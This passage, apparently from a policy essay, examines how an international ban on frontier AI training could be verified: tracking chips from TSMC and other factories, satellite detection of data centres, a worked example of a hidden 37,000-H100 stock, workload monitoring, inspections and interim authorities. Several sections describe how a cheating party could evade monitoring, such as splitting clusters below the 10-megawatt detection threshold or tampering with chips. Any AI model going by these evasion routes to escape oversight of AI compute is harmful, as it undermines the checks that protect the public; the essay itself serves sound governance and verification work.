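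New chips are the easier part, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that parties could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and could halt production if that failed. They set aside political obstacles, but Taiwan's status is a large one. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so Taiwan could hardly sign the treaty as a state, and parties would need a separate arrangement to put inspectors in TSMC's factories.

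Chips already sold are much harder to find. Satellites can spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, because its cooling towers look odd on such a small building. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that owners could deliberately hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

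#### An unrecorded stock of 37,000 chips

A calculation shows what such a gap could hide. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which is half its 8-bit speed. Suppose that it averages 35% of that peak over a long run:

37,000 chips × 0.35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 7.8 million seconds (90 days) ≈ 10²⁶ operations

At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, the chips would cost about $1.2 billion. They would draw around 37 megawatts and make up fewer than one in 500 of the world's AI chips. The table shows how long they would take to reach each proposed limit.

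| Training limit | Where it appears | Time for 37,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | About 21 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues; the AI Act, as a trigger for extra duties | 9 days |
| 10²⁶ | Advice to the EU, as a trigger for extra duties | 90 days |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti; Aguirre | About 2½ years |

If a ban took effect on 1 January 2028 and the register opened a year later, an owner with an unrecorded stock of this size could complete four runs of 10²⁶ operations in that year, each 100 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. If the owner then registered all 37,000 chips, the register would be correct despite those runs.

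Nuclear inspectors who arrive late can recover some of a reactor's past activity from its graphite, but an AI chip keeps no comparable record. Ansari notes that H100s have counters for the operations they perform, but Nvidia built these for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. A register of chips set up late can therefore establish where the chips are now, but not what they did before.

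The delay would also increase the number of uncounted chips. If another five million chips left the factories before tracking began and 5% of them escaped the later count, that would add 250,000 chips, enough for almost seven such clusters. The five million and the 5% are invented for illustration. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if parties track new chips from the start, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

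A cheat could avoid detection by satellite by spreading the 37,000 chips over four sites of about 9 megawatts each. That would make training harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but these models had at most 10 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. It may become possible to train larger models this way.

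The small number of factories will not last either. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought them "probably many years behind". As that supply grows, a register that started at Western suppliers would cover a smaller share of the world's chips. Tracking new chips is therefore the most urgent check, while the search for old ones could take a year or two if tracking had already begun.

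### Monitoring training runs

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Cloud companies already hold useful evidence in their billing records, which show how many chips a customer used, for how long and with what connections. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. But the chips' owners weren't trying to fool it, and nobody has systematically tested it against owners who were.

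The stronger tools would take longer to be ready. Engineers could build a meter into each chip to count its operations, but Ansari found no working prototype and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough new chips into use. Some existing chips can attest to what software they are running, but only one chip at a time, and frontier training uses thousands together.

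Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about equipment that inspectors attach to existing chips, such as taps on the cables between them and power meters in the building. They identify six possible layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own, and outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they found. But until much more research is done, they expect that cheats could get around the devices, whether they are inside the chips or attached to them.

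Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar view from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including designing simple hardware for this one purpose. In another text from the same group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the researchers call themselves "cautious optimists" and warn that industry's own tools are unlikely to protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. The effort so far has been modest. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes "a small group of engineers" working on the problem.

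Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would rather start with the companies' own accounts. Each company would log all the computing it uses and publish how much goes to improving its models and how much to other work, such as serving customers. They argue that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that is 6% of a company's total computing, a firm with a million H100s could still misreport 60,000 of them, more than the stock in the example above. Reports this accurate might be good enough to check a slowdown, but they wouldn't reveal every run above 10²⁴ operations.

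Much of the evidence about declared training runs could survive a delay in monitoring if developers preserved it. Ansari describes proposals under which a developer regularly saves copies of a model during training and records the order of the training data. A checker can later repeat part of the run and see whether the results match. A developer could do this from the first day and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, as Philippe and Mian suggest for the archives of a weapons programme. Inspectors could then examine the records years later, once the tools were ready, but they would have no copies to examine from an undeclared run.

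The alternative is to switch the chips off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require this for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is no expert, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would be "what would let data centers turn back on". On this view, a delay in monitoring does not weaken the ban but makes it far more expensive, since the same data centres serve millions of customers. Governments would be under heavy pressure to make exceptions.

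### Inspecting

Inspection needs less new technology than anything else on the list. Ansari rates on-site visits as deployable now, and Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would need relatively little preparation. These methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret cluster of 37,000 chips would need builders, electricians and engineers as well as researchers, any of whom might reveal it.

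A ban on frontier AI could leave the inspectors' manual until later, but the right to inspect cannot wait, because a government that is already cheating will not grant it later. The TPNW's drafters dropped such a right. An AI ban could establish it in one sentence that also covers short-notice visits to undeclared sites.

The manual would take time, partly because inspections could expose secrets. An inspector who can see what a chip is doing may also be able to copy the model it is running, which a rival company or army would want. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides guard, where a checker could analyse records without taking them away. Parties would need to build these clusters and agree on who held the keys. Ansari cites a scheme whose most demanding level of audit, with surprise visits and laboratory tests on sample chips, is not yet feasible.

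Ansari argues, though, that inspectors' equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, which is the IAEA's standard. A state with a good laboratory could alter one chip fairly easily, but it would have to alter thousands. It could do more damage by planting a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip from that line. This is another reason to have inspectors at the factories early.

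### Naming an authority

No body exists that could run such checks. The new dialogue between the United States and China is only a place to talk. The White House accord with six companies provides for external auditors, but they would work for the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

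Members of the TPNW could postpone choosing a verification authority because none of them would be inspected by it. In an AI ban between major powers, the governments with the most to hide would take part from the start. If the treaty left the choice of authority to later consensus, any of them could block it without breaking a rule, as happened with biological weapons.

The history of nuclear diplomacy suggests that this is more than an administrative question. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. In one account summarised in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead. The NPT succeeded two decades later, when both superpowers were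 vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China could similarly see an authority whose chip records came mainly from American companies as an attempt to lock in an American lead in AI.

Research is less useful here than it is on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation.

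The permanent organisation can wait, as long as the treaty names an interim one. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives that role to an executive council that starts with the United States and China. The draft also supports each country's own efforts to verify the other's compliance. Two powers may not need an international agency at first. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites. A later treaty could make a bilateral arrangement international, though other countries would resent having no say in the meantime.

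### What 29 months would mean

The TPNW's timetable would be too slow for AI. In the earlier example, a nuclear-armed state that ratified in January 2028 could wait about 29 months, until about May 2030, for members to vote on its elimination plan.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would double about seven times in 29 months, a 128-fold increase. If AI systems could do an eight-hour job at ratification, they would be able to do a job of about 1,000 hours, or six months' full-time work, by the time members voted.

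This calculation only illustrates how much a ban might have to catch up with if developers kept training while diplomats settled the checks. If the doubling took eight months instead of four, task length would grow about twelvefold. With four-month doubling, a vote in December 2028, the earliest date in the example, would cut the wait to 11 months and the increase to about sevenfold. A ban that worked would also slow the trend, and the length of a task does not measure how dangerous a system is.

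It counts just as heavily against waiting for perfect checks before imposing a ban. On the estimate above, meters inside chips would take five and a half to eight years, a delay that nobody who thinks the danger is near could accept. That is long enough for at least sixteen doublings, or more than 65,000-fold growth, which is too far to extrapolate meaningfully.

### Why rivals would want checks from the first day

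Austria has no reason to worry that Tonga is secretly keeping nuclear weapons, so the members of the TPNW could put off verification. An AI ban that bound the United States and China would be different, because each wants the technology it would be giving up and would expect the other to be tempted to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe the problem as "one-sided restraint", in which the state that complies falls behind the one that does not. Knowing this, both may refuse to stop. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, makes the same case for general readers.

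Scher and colleagues put the American lead at about six months. In that time, the 37,000 chips in the example could complete two runs of 10²⁶ operations. A country that discovered a violation after a year might already have lost its lead.

Still, rivals can leave a rule unverified if each would follow it even if the other did not. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections, although the Soviet Union then cheated on a vast scale. The Americans could accept it because they had already given up those weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence. The unwritten promise by Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions is similar, since each probably wanted this for his own forces anyway. The same reasoning would apply to an AI ban only if the governments involved were willing to follow it whatever their rivals did.

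They might if they shared MIRI's view of the danger, because a government that cheated would also be harming itself. Verification would then matter mainly for reassurance. But both governments would have to hold this view at the same time, and each would have to believe that the other held it. A secret programme could also stop short of superintelligence and still give its owner better weapons or a stronger economy. As long as officials see AI mainly as a race, as Bessent's remarks suggest they do, they will want to inspect the other side's chips.

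Countries without frontier AI companies could adopt a ban now and defer every check without giving anything up, as most TPNW members did. Such a treaty would probably have a clean record for the same reason the TPNW does.

### The case for banning first

The best argument for deferring verification is that nobody has built superintelligence, so there is no stockpile to count or dismantle and no history of secret production to reconstruct. Several bans on weapons that armies had not yet deployed have held with little or no verification, and an AI ban agreed early enough might do the same.

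That holds for the finished system but not for the chips and models it would be built from. The 20 million chips are already in use for ordinary business, and companies already have the most capable models. Armies had good substitutes for blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit, but companies and governments see none for better AI, and they are spending accordingly.

Supporters also expect a ban to change opinion before it changes behaviour. It could build on existing public concern. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that josefely quotes, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. A norm could work better on AI than on nuclear weapons in one respect, because private companies do most of the AI work and their engineers can resign, speak to journalists or refuse a project. A law or treaty would give them a reason to cite. But the TPNW has yet to change the policy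 of any government that wants nuclear weapons, and a norm on AI would have even less time to work.

Timing is a better reason to defer some checks. Hatz describes research on the years after 1945, when the shock of the bomb made governments briefly consider proposals that would normally have sounded naive. Baker and colleagues imagine a similar opening after an AI-enabled attack or a narrow escape. Leaders might then have a few weeks to agree to stop, and a drafter who insisted on finishing the inspection manual first could lose the whole treaty. The core group in 2017 made the same judgement when it refused to ask for more time. The lesson for AI is to write the manual before a crisis, but if nobody has, a quick ban with a few checks would be better than no ban.

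### Clauses that would bound a deferral

If a drafter has to leave something open, the most useful way to limit the damage is to write into the treaty what happens if the parties miss the deadline. Letting the treaty lapse, as Finke's cap on computing could, would benefit any government that wanted it to fail. Requiring unverified chips to be switched off until the parties agree would put pressure on anyone who wants to use them, but it would also make governments less willing to sign.

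| Clause | What it would do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Power off by default | Chips that inspectors cannot verify stay switched off | Covers only chips they know about; expensive |
| Declaration within 30 days | Each party lists its chips, data centres and current training runs | Nobody can check it at first, but a false entry becomes a breach that inspectors can prove later |
| Duty to keep records | Developers save copies of their models during training and publish fingerprints of them | No use for secret runs |
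| Factory tracking from signature | Parties record new chips before the treaty formally takes effect | Needs a separate arrangement for Taiwan |
| Interim authority with majority votes | Someone can inspect from the first day, and no single party can block a decision | Major powers may insist on a veto |
| Falling threshold | The training limit drops each year unless parties vote to keep it | Lower limits are harder to police |
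| Dated checks with a default | Stricter limits apply automatically if parties miss the date | May put governments off joining |

The TPNW has the declaration but not the rest. It also sets a deadline for destroying weapons, which a state can meet without any agreed way to check that it did. An AI treaty should instead set its firmest deadline for the checks, and that deadline would have to be soon. Harack and colleagues' "few years" would be a generous limit for monitoring equipment, but a register of new chips could be due within months, because few factories make the chips and the technique already exists.

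A few governments could put some of these clauses into practice before any ban. For instance, the United States, China, the Netherlands and South Korea could agree to record new chips at the factory without promising to limit how anyone uses them. The count would then already be under way if a ban followed. Even without a ban, each government would have learned more about the others' computing power at little cost.
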